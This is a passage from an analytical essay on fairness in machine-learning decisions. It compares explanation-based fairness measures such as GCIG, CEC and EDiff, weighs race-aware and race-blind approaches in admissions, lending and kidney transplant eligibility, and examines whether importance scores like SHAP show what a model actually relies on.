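Two related measures compare how stable explanations are across groups. *GESD* (2026) measures whether one group's importance scores change more than another's when the inputs change slightly. *MESD* (2026) extends the comparison to combinations such as race and gender, since a model could be fair between men and women and between racial groups but still unfair to Black women. The paper's reason for measuring stability is that different people have different features, so their explanations should differ.

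Unstable explanations disadvantage anyone who wants to act on them. But two groups can have equally stable explanations that rely on different features, so neither measure tests the equal-importance rule.

### What equal importance costs

The reported losses of accuracy are small, but F1 is a poor way to measure them on German credit. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks. A bank that approved everyone would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of

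$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235.$$

The ordinary network in the CEC experiments scored only 0.826. A method could make a network nearly useless for choosing between applicants while barely changing its F1.

At least one of the networks Popoola and Sheppard trained seems to have approved everybody. It was trained on German credit with the CEC penalty but no penalty for unequal error rates. Its F1 was 0.8235 and its gap in error rates was exactly zero, the same figures as for a network that approves everybody. They also report that very strong CEC penalties pushed networks towards nearly constant predictions. AUC is more informative here because approving everybody doesn't improve it. With the full method, AUC fell by about 0.04 on German credit and 0.03 on Adult income.

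The next table lists the four measures. Their downsides are measured in different units and on different models, so the table doesn't show which measure has the smallest downside.

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it varies | Reported cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPF-FAE | A person's features, as closely as the data allow | Group, by comparing two real people | 0.8 points on average for dropping the flagged features, 1.8 for penalising them |
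| EDiff | Every feature except the protected attribute | The protected attribute of one person | Average F1 rank falls from 2.06 to 4.11 among nine methods |
| GCIG | The whole person and the true label | The group average used as the reference input | F1 changes by between −0.004 and +0.007 |
| CEC | Financial features (approximately), true label and reference input | Group, and with it any unmatched features | F1 falls by 0.011 to 0.022 on the three real datasets, and AUC by 0.003 to 0.042 |

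## Judging results and allowing group membership as an input

Rules about inputs can make a model less accurate. They can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, because the same fact can mean different things about people from different groups. Critics of these rules want to judge a model by its results and let it use group membership where that improves the results.

### When the same fact means different things

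In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a minority whose schools steer the most talented students towards engineering and the less talented towards finance. The majority's schools do the reverse. A firm that knows only the majority's habits looks for finance graduates, so it picks the weaker minority candidates. It could hire both groups at equal rates and still make this mistake, because it ignores which group a candidate belongs to.

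Their alternative is that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar decisions:

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $d$ measures how different two people are for this task, from 0 to 1, $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities of each decision for person $x$, and $D$ is the distance between two such sets. If two candidates are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the job can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' definition has the same form but compares reasoning instead of decisions. The distance $d$ can also depend on group membership, so a minority engineer and a majority finance graduate may count as close.

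Much then depends on who sets the distance. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

Education Week (2024) describes a study in which low exam scores predicted earning a degree less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a college that knows only whether each applicant's score is high or low.

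| | Group A | Group B | Estimate that ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 360 applicants, 80% would graduate | 40 applicants, 80% would graduate | 80% |
| Low score | 540 applicants, 40% would graduate | 60 applicants, 70% would graduate | 43% |

Nine tenths of the low scorers belong to group A, so a model that ignores group gives every low scorer a chance of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43%. That is 3 points too high for group A and 27 points too low for group B. The error is larger for group B because the smaller group has less influence on the average, and a larger sample with the same mix of applicants would give the same result. An accurate model has to break the equal-importance rule, since a high score adds 40 points to an applicant's chances in group A but only 10 in group B.

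### More graduates and more minority students

Suppose the college has 430 places. If it ignores group membership, it admits all 400 high scorers and fills the other 30 places at random from the low scorers, who all look the same. On average, 27 of those places go to group A and 3 to group B. If the college uses group membership, all 30 go to group B.

| | Students from group B | Expected graduates |
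|---|---|---|
| Group ignored | 43 | 333 |
| Group used | 70 | 341 |

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, found in an empirical example from college admissions that including race could increase both equity and efficiency. Their main, more general result is that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions but not the predictions themselves. However many students a college wants from each group, it will get the most graduates by taking those with the best chances of graduating within that group, which requires the most accurate ranking it can get. If it wants more students from one group, it can lower that group's cut-off.

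The gain in equity isn't guaranteed. If only 20% of the low scorers in group B would graduate, a college using an accurate model would give all 30 spare places to group A, and group B would have 40 students instead of 43. The college could still choose a lower cut-off for group B, but that would be a separate decision from using a better model.

There is also evidence that race adds little in practice. Sanchez (2025), a research report for ACT, concluded that leaving race and ethnicity out of models of college success introduces no notable bias and may even make them fairer. ACT has an interest in this result because it sells an admissions test, and the report recommends using ACT scores together with school grades. The finding is still compatible with Kleinberg's, because race can help only if the other features predict outcomes differently in each group, and the size of that difference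 will vary with the data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal records, a difference that seems well established. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk and can lead judges to treat them too harshly. For this reason, Wisconsin and some other places use separate risk tools for men and women.

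In a 2023 version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove a stronger claim. If a college values both academic preparation and diversity, in whatever proportion, most of the popular fairness rules they study will almost always lead it to a policy that some other available policy beats on both counts. This happens to the college in the example that ignores group, which gets fewer graduates and fewer students from group B than it could. One prominent rule requires admitting every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

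The same criticism applies to rules that equalise results. Suppose a blood test for diabetes is worth the trouble for 50% of one racial group and 30% of another. A clinic that tests both groups at the same rate must either test people who have too little to gain or miss people who need the test. On this version of the rival view, a result is good if it leaves people better off, which equal testing rates don't guarantee.

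Someone can accept all of this arithmetic and still object to racial classification on principle. A public college that sorts applicants by race may convey that race is part of what a person deserves, and they object to that message even if more students graduate. Low scorers in group A can also complain that they had a 5% chance of a place when the college ignored group and now have none, although some people with the same score get in. American courts have moved towards opposing racial classification on principle. According to *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020), the case law bars formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose.

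Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that an algorithm isn't neutral even before somebody adds race to it, because its designers have already made choices that affect who benefits. The example supports this, because the 43% estimate reflects group A being nine times as large, which has nothing to do with anyone's merit. This weakens the claim that low scorers in group A were entitled to their 5%, but it doesn't address the worry about the message the policy sends, which depends on how people understand the policy.

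### Hiding the attribute after training

A compromise is to let the program use the protected attribute during training, so that it can equalise results, but not when it makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this leads to arbitrary differences within each group.

The researchers first invented 2,000 job candidates. The employer had always hired on experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair. The researchers then used an existing method to train a model that would hire men and women at similar rates without using anyone's sex as an input. The model nearly achieved this by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience were denied jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some long-haired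 men with less experience gained jobs.

Employers would not knowingly give a hiring model people's hair length, so the researchers repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted an applicant's sex only weakly (an AUC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5). Even so, when the researchers used the method to equalise admissions, it changed 43 students from accepted to rejected, including 5 women whose files resembled a typical man's.

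Separate cut-offs worked better than hiding sex. Without any correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The method that hid sex could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. The way to raise the women's rate with the least loss of accuracy is to admit the women just below the cut-off and turn away the men just above it. A method that has to infer sex will make some of these swaps with the wrong people. On a census income dataset, the women's rate was 29% of the men's with sex hidden and 53% with separate cut-offs, again at equal accuracy.

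These results count against hiding the attribute to equalise rates, but not against Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, which would ignore hair length because it predicts nothing among people of the same sex.

Defenders of equal importance can reply that unequal importance affects incentives. Germino and colleagues illustrated this with a woman who learns to avoid debt. At the college, a high score helps applicants from group A four times as much as it helps applicants from group B, so those in group B have less reason to study for the test. If studying also prepares them for their courses, an accurate model could leave them worse prepared.

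Hiding the attribute distorts incentives too. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers a graduate admissions rule, of the kind Lipton and colleagues tested, that equalises rates by favouring fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning then has a reason not to, and the field may stay as male as before. Separate cut-offs avoid this because the strongest candidates in each group still come first. They do not solve the college's problem, where the weight on the score itself differs between groups.

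### Testing a lender's prices

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) argues that American lending law makes a similar mistake when it tries to prevent discrimination by controlling inputs. The argument uses data on Boston mortgage applications and an imaginary lender that sets prices by predicting who will default. *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis, 2023) describes how the lender learns from 2,000 past customers and then prices loans for 2,000 new ones. Gillis considers three ways to restrict which inputs the lender may use.

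- The lender could delete the protected characteristic. But the remaining data predicted whether a borrower was older or younger than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.9. Richer modern data would probably do better still.
- It could delete proxies as well. These are hard to define, and an algorithm can often work out the characteristic from combinations of other features better than from an obvious proxy such as a zip code.
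- It could use only features on an approved list. This costs a lot of accuracy, and the familiar features on the list can still act as proxies. It can also entrench disadvantage. Someone with no conventional credit record may be a good risk, but the lender can't find out if the rules forbid it to look at anything else.

In a related simulation with real mortgage data, Gillis and Spiess found that restricting the inputs can have little effect on disparity and can even widen the gaps in price. This can happen when the excluded feature was lowering prices for the group that already pays more. Suppose women have lower incomes than men and pay slightly more for loans, even though they repay more reliably than men on the same income. A lender that can't use sex will overstate women's risk and charge them even more. The size of the effect in a real market is uncertain because Gillis had to simulate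 the defaults from a model of which applications past lenders had rejected, adjusted to match published default rates. If those lenders were biased, the simulated defaults include some of that bias.

Gillis proposes that regulators test lenders' prices directly. A regulator could run a lender's pricing rule on a set of borrowers and check whether similar borrowers from different groups pay similar prices, and whether a new rule widens or narrows existing gaps between groups.

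The obvious danger, which worried Prince and Schwarcz, is that a lender with data on race may be tempted to use it against minority customers. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* focuses on inputs for similar reasons. Its Input Accountability Test applies a statistical check to the inputs of a decision process and is meant to stop a model from systematically penalising members of protected groups.

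Checking only rates wouldn't catch every abuse either. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that could have equal hiring rates while deliberately picking unqualified minority candidates, so that their failure will justify excluding the group later. They propose that a trusted party hold the personal data and classify people under the public measure of similarity, while the company only states what it wants to achieve. This would make misuse harder, but lenders would have to hand over a task they now do themselves. Lipton and colleagues point out that hiding group membership from a firm doesn't remove the temptation to misuse data, because a firm that must equalise rates without seeing the attribute has a reason to collect features that reveal it.

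### Equal predictive values

Anyone who judges results has to decide which ones to compare. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, claims that the only right comparison is between groups' predictive values. On this view, a procedure is non-discriminatory if these values are equal, which means that a given decision is equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to. Hinsch calls this procedural fairness, but in the terms used so far it is an outcome measure, because it depends only on the decisions, the groups and what people go on to do.

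Take the bank from the first section that approved 60 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would not have repaid | 28 of 40 (70%) | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

This bank had no gap in equal opportunity, since it approved 80% of the good applicants of each sex. Hinsch would say it discriminates against men, at least in its refusals, because a refused man has a 30% chance of being a good risk, compared with 14% for a refused woman.

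Hinsch prefers this comparison because it relies on what a bank knows when it decides. True-positive rates are calculated among the people who would repay, and nobody can identify them at that point. The bank does know whom it is refusing, and a sound estimate should use all the available evidence. True-positive rates can also be equal by accident, when unequal predictive values offset different rates of repayment.

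However, applicants may know more about themselves than the bank does. Hinsch discusses an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb, and replies that airport security can't always be required to act on what passengers know. That seems right for security staff, but a woman who is sure she would repay a loan can reasonably ask how often the bank refuses women who would repay. An auditor can estimate the answer afterwards without the bank having to take her word.

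Hinsch also argues against banning protected attributes. A list of forbidden features doesn't explain why using them is wrong, and it omits many other sources of disadvantage, such as social background. Bans can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Women on average cause fewer traffic accidents than men, for example, but pay the same for insurance where insurers must ignore sex. An ambitious woman whom an employer passes over because other women tend to leave may still protest, "Don't judge me by my group!" Hinsch answers that she belongs to many groups at once, defined by her education, age and record as well as her sex, and that all statistical prediction relies on such groups. A feature counts as relevant if it predicts the outcome, whether or not it causes it. This is a fair description of how models work, but she objects to being treated that way, so she has little reason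 to be satisfied with the answer.

The criterion also has a statistical problem, because a lender can violate it even when it estimates every risk accurately and uses one cut-off for everybody. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Half of the men it refuses have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 50%, while all the women it refuses have a risk of 30%. Then 40% of the refused men would default and 30% of the refused women, so the predictive values differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues include precision, a predictive value, among the measures they criticise. Hinsch allows some tolerance around exact equality, but this helps only when the groups have similar spreads of risk.

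A lender can also pass the test while discriminating on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that looks only at neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If people in a poor neighbourhood default at the same rate whatever their race, the scores are equally accurate for each group there. The bank can then use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live among riskier neighbours. Hinsch has a partial defence, because the account also requires a reasonable level of predictive success, and this bank ignores its best evidence. But Hinsch doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

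A practice can pass Hinsch's test and still be unjust, because it could place too heavy a burden on some people or leave women with too few senior posts. Hinsch treats both as questions of distributive justice. An employer could therefore owe women a larger share of its senior posts even if its hiring model treated every applicant fairly.

### Race in kidney medicine

The remaining objection is distrust of whoever sets the adjustment. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by a number called eGFR, which a formula estimates from a patient's age, sex and blood creatinine level. For many years the formulas also included race. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that a Black patient got a higher estimate, indicating healthier kidneys, than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. ConsultantLive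 puts the difference at about 16 to 18%.

The race adjustment to eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, used group membership as an input, and it harmed Black patients. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. With a 16% adjustment, a Black patient reached 20 only when the same formula without the adjustment would have given about 17. HCPLive (2026) reports that the higher figures also delayed referrals to specialists, so many patients joined the list late.

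The national transplant network banned formulas that include race in July 2022. In January 2023, it told hospitals to find the Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment, and to credit them with the waiting time they had lost. Hospitals had to know each patient's race to make this correction, even though the new formula doesn't use it.

A study of 181,314 transplant candidates, 56,344 of them Black, measured the effects. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than 21,000 Black candidates regained waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for non-Black patients didn't change significantly, and white patients still had the highest rate.

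Earlier figures from UNOS (2024), which runs the network, show the same trend. Black recipients' share of kidney transplants rose by 1.8 percentage points, and a Black patient's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 points. Deaths on the waiting list fell for Black candidates, but they also fell for every other group, so the policy can't be the only cause.

Some other patients may have lost out, because a larger share of kidneys for Black recipients means a smaller share for everyone else. The total number of transplants was growing during the study, which may have hidden a small loss among people who would otherwise have been ahead in the queue. The benefits were also uneven among Black patients. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings got extra time in the first year, and that most of these patients were older, female and heavier.

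More transplants for Black patients don't show that the new formula is more accurate, since a formula that underestimated their kidney function would also move them up the list. A better check is whether the same estimate predicts the same outcome in both groups. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing 'Race Adjustment' May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) describes a study that compared how long patients took to reach kidney failure. With a race-free formula that uses creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin C, Black patients took 21 months on average and white patients 26. The gap was smaller with the race-free formula based on creatinine alone. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the study had only 289 Black patients and 152 white ones. Even so, two race-free formulas may differ in how much waiting time they give Black patients.

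Supporters of blindness can fairly say that a ban on using race would have prevented the original harm. The public standard that Dwork and colleagues propose as a safeguard would not have been enough, because the kidney formula was public and doctors used it anyway. Those who judge by results can reply that they would also have condemned the adjustment if it made Black patients seem healthier than they were. They can add that nobody could have measured the harm or restored the lost waiting time without recording race. But their approach needs someone to keep checking the results, and the patients had lost years of waiting time before anyone corrected the formula.

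## Whether importance scores show what a model relies on

A bank can promise to give sex no weight, or to give income the same weight for everyone. An outsider usually needs importance scores to check either promise, and all four measures of equal importance assume that these scores track how much a model uses each feature. This is true in a linear model with independent features, but in other models the scores can mislead, and even a score of zero can mean more than one thing.

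### What a score of zero means

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both features average 0, and one person has a value of 1 for both. How much of that person's output of 1 comes from $x_2$?

Calculating a Shapley value requires estimating the output from only some of the features. One way to estimate it from $x_2$ alone is to set $x_2$ to 1 and let $x_1$ vary as it does in the population. The estimate stays at 0 because the formula ignores $x_2$. The other way is to infer from $x_2 = 1$ that $x_1$ must also be 1, which raises the estimate to 1.

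| Features available | Guess by setting | Guess by learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the setting version, adding $x_2$ never changes the guess, so $x_2$ scores 0. In the learning version, $x_2$ changes the guess by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so it scores 0.5. Both calculations are correct, but the setting version measures whether the formula uses a feature, while the learning version measures whether the feature carries information about the output.

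People use the name SHAP for scores computed by learning and for scores computed by setting. Popoola and Sheppard's survey defines SHAP by learning, while *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) computed it by setting when testing it on images of handwritten digits. An audit that reports only "SHAP scores" is therefore ambiguous whenever features are correlated, as they nearly always are when proxies are a concern.

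The insurer's premium, in pounds, is $10 + 3x$, where $x$ is driving hours. The setting version gives sex a score of zero. But an auditor could add sex to the list of features and use the learning version. The average premium is £16, and a man who drives 3 hours pays £19. Learning his sex before his hours raises the estimate of his premium by £3, because the average man also drives 3 hours. Learning it after his hours changes nothing. Sex therefore scores £1.50, the average of the two changes.

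The same calculation gives his sex a score of £1 under the corrected premium of $12 + 2x$, so a nonzero score doesn't reliably identify a proxy. The learning version gives sex a nonzero score in any model that charges for something men do more. A rule that required a score of zero would pass both premiums under the setting version and fail both under the learning version.

Raskutti and colleagues give another example that makes the choice harder. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a model that outputs their average gives every real person the same output as the original model. Unlike the learning version, the setting version can distinguish the two models, but only by considering people for whom $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the data contain no such people.

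#### Five kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues argue that many disputes about importance are really about what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They recast five fairness criteria in terms of irrelevance.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Group membership carries no information about the decision |
| Equalized odds | Group membership carries no information about the decision among people with the same true outcome |
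| Proxy fairness | A feature carries no information about group membership beyond what the other features carry |
| Individual fairness | A small change in the protected attribute leaves a person's score unchanged |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing people's group membership leaves the decisions unchanged |

Sex can be irrelevant in the sense of demographic parity and still affect every decision. Suppose a lender approves men with even account numbers and women with odd ones. It approves half of each group, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

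The scheme is useful for asking an auditor which kind of irrelevance a score is meant to establish, but two of the matches are loose. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, lets the measure of similarity depend on group membership, so it doesn't always require the attribute to have no effect. For counterfactual fairness, the formula in *Null importance* compares the distribution of decisions if everyone were a man with the distribution if everyone were a woman. The premium that charges men $16 + 2u$ and women $16 - 2u$ would pass this test, although it fails the original definition of counterfactual fairness.

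#### When effects cancel

If a model ignores a feature, the setting version and integrated gradients both give that feature a score of zero. But a feature the model uses can also score zero, because its positive and negative effects can cancel. This happened at the bank with separate formulas for men and women, where sex scored zero for the first pair of applicants. Raskutti and colleagues say they haven't shown that such cancellation is common. Still, an auditor can use a nonzero score of either kind to show that a model uses sex, but can't use a zero score to rule this out.

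*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), a follow-up by Wang and colleagues, the group behind GPF-FAE, treats near-zero SHAP scores for the protected attribute as confirmation that a training method made models procedurally fair. Yet a model's outcomes can stay unequal when this score is near zero, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss earlier research.

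### Differences that come from the reference input

GCIG compares one person with the average member of each group, and it can be above zero even when a model treats both groups the same, as with a bank that uses a single formula. Suppose a model outputs $x_1 + x_2$ for everybody, an applicant has the values (3, 2), and the two group averages are (1, 1) and (2, 1). The applicant's importance scores are (2, 1) relative to the first average and (1, 1) relative to the second. After scaling to length 1, they are about 0.32 apart, while the ordinary networks in Popoola and Sheppard's main experiments averaged between 0.17 and 0.19. (The pseudocode in their paper scales the scores differently from the text and gives 0.24 here, which is still higher.) One invented applicant can't show how much of the networks' GCIG came from the reference inputs, but the example shows that a GCIG that large can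 occur without any difference in treatment.

The explanation is in the same researchers' argument against separate reference inputs, from their paper on CEC, the measure for matched pairs. Take two people, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and measure each from their own group's average, $b$ and $\tilde{b}$. If the model gives feature $k$ the weight $w_k$ for both, their scores differ by

$$w_k\,(x_k - \tilde{x}_k) + w_k\,(\tilde{b}_k - b_k).$$

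Popoola and Sheppard, who designed GCIG, warn that the second term is spurious because it reflects how the groups differ, not how the model treats them. But GCIG compares a person with themselves, so $x_k - \tilde{x}_k$ is zero. In a linear model, the spurious term is therefore all that GCIG measures before scaling.

In a more complicated model, GCIG may pick up real differences in treatment as well as differences between the group averages, but the score doesn't separate the two. The defence of using these averages would be that they provide context.

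Scaling creates a further problem for models with few features. Any premium based only on driving hours gives each customer a single score, which scaling turns into plus or minus 1. A customer who drives 5 hours is above the average for both sexes, so the distance is 0. A customer who drives 2 hours is above the average woman and below the average man, so the distance is 2, the largest possible. The premiums $10 + 3x$ and $12 + 2x$ both produce these distances, so GCIG is the same for both, whereas without scaling it favoured the better one.

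#### What remains when matched people differ

CEC avoids the spurious term by using the same reference input for both people, but the first term remains. In the same model, suppose the matched applicants have the values (3, 2) and (2, 2), and the reference input is (1, 1). Their scores are again (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the distance is 0.32, which CEC halves to 0.16. CEC gives this result even though the applicants differ by only one unit in one feature and the model applies the same rule to both.

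Better matches shrink this residue. Popoola and Sheppard also present a theorem that a shared reference input isolates discrimination. But the proof assumes that the model's weights are roughly constant along the paths to both people, so the model applies the same weights to both. That leaves no difference in weighting to isolate, and the theorem describes only the residue. A separate result shows that CEC is almost always above zero when the weights do differ. Together, the results mean that a positive score could come from either the residue or a difference in weighting.

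Their synthetic data give some idea of how large the residue can be. The researchers generated the financial features independently of group, but 39% of people still fell into the "hidden bias" regime under an ordinary network. Some of that bias could be genuine, because the network also had five proxy features, though the proxies had no bearing on the true labels.

One of the fairness methods in the comparison adjusts each group's cut-off after training. On the synthetic data, its CEC was 0.601, while the ordinary network's was 0.293. Moving a cut-off shouldn't change how a network weighs anyone's income, so it isn't clear what the score measured in this case.

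### Perfect scores and p-values

Any model that does not use the protected attribute as an input has an EDiff of zero, the best possible score, however strong its proxies are. An insurer can therefore improve its EDiff just by deleting sex from the model. The original premium of $10 + 2x + 4s$ has an EDiff of 4, because the importance score for sex moves from −2 to 2, while the refitted $10 + 3x$ has an EDiff of zero.

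EDiff can also be too high. In the Adult income data, changing only a person's sex can produce a woman whose "relationship" is still "husband", a combination with few if any examples in the training data. The network's output for such a record may be arbitrary, but it still counts fully toward EDiff.

Germino and colleagues chose FastSHAP to estimate the scores during training partly because its explanations had proved faithful in earlier tests. But training rewards the network for low estimates, so it could learn to exploit errors in the estimates as well as to treat people more alike. Recomputing the scores after training with a slower, more exact method would show whether the network had exploited such errors.

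#### The number of pairs and the quality of matches

GPF-FAE reports a p-value, which depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the effect. Suppose men's and women's importance scores for income differ by 0.3 standard deviations on average. An ordinary test comparing the two averages would give a p-value of about 0.34 with 20 people in each group, 0.03 with 100 and 0.000002 with 500. GPF-FAE uses a different statistic, but its p-value depends on sample size in the same way. A bank that tested 20 pairs could therefore call its model fair while a regulator that tested 100 called it unfair, without either making a mistake. Reporting the discrepancy with a margin of error would avoid this.

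The very high ratings are also odd. If two random samples come from the same population, the p-value averages 0.5, but Wang and colleagues' fair networks scored 0.94 or more on eight of nine datasets. The likely reason is that each man is matched with a very similar woman, which makes the two groups' scores more alike than those of random halves of the same data. The test shuffles everyone together to create such halves and compares the matched groups with them.

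On the German credit data, where matches were poor, the fair network scored 0.525, about what two random samples would give. The rating therefore depends on the quality of the matches as well as the model. Good matches can even hide a small but consistent difference in treatment, because random halves differ by more than that. Swapping scores only within each pair, instead of shuffling them among everyone, would make the test more sensitive.

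#### Whether scoring methods agree

Wang and colleagues used importance scores to pick their unfair networks, so their test on logistic regressions is better evidence for the scores. The choice of scoring method hardly mattered in that test. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (a person's values times the model's sensitivity at that point) gave ratings with correlations close to 1 on every dataset.

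But a logistic regression is linear until the last step, which turns a total into a probability, and the researchers had standardised every feature to average zero. All three methods reduce to the same formula, weight times value, when they are applied before that step with the average person as the reference input. The algebra therefore nearly guarantees that they agree here, and their agreement doesn't show that they would agree on neural networks, where auditors need them more.

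*GESD* gives some reason to doubt that importance scores show what a model relies on. In its experiments, SHAP alone would have shown no difference between the subgroups' explanations, but a combination of explanation methods showed one. SHAP may have missed a real difference, or the combination may have created a spurious one. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the models used their features.

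### The same score for opposite behaviour

Two properties make SHAP and integrated gradients attractive. They are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between a person's output and the reference output. They are also linear, meaning that if features don't interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these properties can fail to show how a model behaves.

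Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both use an income of £50,000 as the reference input. Bank A adds 1 point for each £1,000 above that. Bank B adds 2 points for each £1,000 up to £56,000, then subtracts half a point for each £1,000 beyond it. An applicant with £60,000 gains 10 points at either bank, so any importance method that satisfies completeness must give income a score of 10 at both. But another £1,000 of income would earn the applicant 1 more point at Bank A and half a point less at Bank B.

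The theorem extends this idea to any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks. Someone who has only complete and linear scores can't reliably do better than guessing whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two models can behave in opposite ways near the applicant despite sharing a score, or identically despite having different scores.

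This matters for Germino and colleagues' argument about incentives, because a woman who has the same importance score for income as a man still can't tell whether earning more would help her as much as it would help him.

"Reliably" is a demanding standard here, because it requires a method to work for every model in the class, and a method may work better on a bank's actual model than on Bank B's. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. For example, one team studying clinical trials inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results for patient survival.

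Linear models are an exception, because the scores do identify their behaviour. The proof also requires features with more than a few possible values, so it covers income and driving hours but not sex recorded as male or female. For sex, an auditor can change the entry and run the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues take a similar approach to other features. They recommend defining the question exactly, then running the model many times to answer it. An auditor could test whether extra income helps men and women equally by adding £1,000 to every applicant's income and comparing the average effect on men and women. This would expose Bank B's rule at once. The test requires access to the model and can still create unrealistic applicants when features are correlated, but its result has a clear meaning.

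#### Scoring features in groups

Bilodeau and colleagues assume models with many bends, like Bank B's. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It also proves that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where single-feature scores fail.

The model that outputs $x_1$ shows the appeal of joint scores. The setting and learning versions divide the credit differently, but both give the pair a total of 1. Fairness, though, often depends on how the credit is divided. If an auditor scores sex and driving hours together, a man who drives 3 hours gets a joint score of £3 under $10 + 3x$. The auditor can't tell from that total how much is for driving and how much is for being a man.

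#### Averaging over orders

Another criticism applies specifically to Shapley values. Suppose schooling affects people's jobs, jobs affect income, and only income affects repayment. Once a bank knows an applicant's income, schooling adds nothing to the prediction. But a Shapley value based on predictive accuracy averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Schooling improves the prediction when it comes first, so it gets a positive score. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain like this to show that a bank can't use such a score to determine whether it could drop a feature without losing accuracy. A bank that kept asking about schooling because of the score would be collecting information it didn't need.

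#### Uneven quality

The scores may also be worse for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard's survey reports that explanations tend to be of lower quality for demographic minorities, which would make scores harder to compare across groups. Suppose a model treats men and women alike, but the estimates for women contain more random error. Women's scores will be more spread out, and because GPF-FAE detects differences in spread, it could wrongly report unequal treatment.

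Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no method that explains a model after training can certify procedural fairness. This is hard to reconcile with their own CEC paper, which recommends the measure to auditors as quantitative evidence of consistent reasoning. The claim also seems too strong in general. If a model takes sex as an input, an auditor who can run it freely can find out whether sex affects a given decision by changing only that input. The claim is more convincing for proxies, because deciding how much of the weight on driving hours stands in for sex requires assumptions about what causes accidents.

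Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) are more favourable in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*. They argue that explanations can help diagnose bias, whether the system produced it or it reflects inequality in society, although this depends on who receives the explanations, what resources they have and the limits of current techniques. Importance scores are better suited to diagnosis than to certification, which is a more demanding task. A high score for "relationship" in an income model gives an auditor good reason to test that feature further, even if the exact number means little.

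### Testing the scores on known rules

The surest way to test whether an importance score reflects how much a model uses a feature is to compute it for a model whose use of each feature is already known. Raskutti and colleagues did this with ten artificial datasets, each with 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. The researchers wrote the formula linking the other six to the outcome, and when a method needed a model to explain, they generally gave it that formula instead of a trained approximation.

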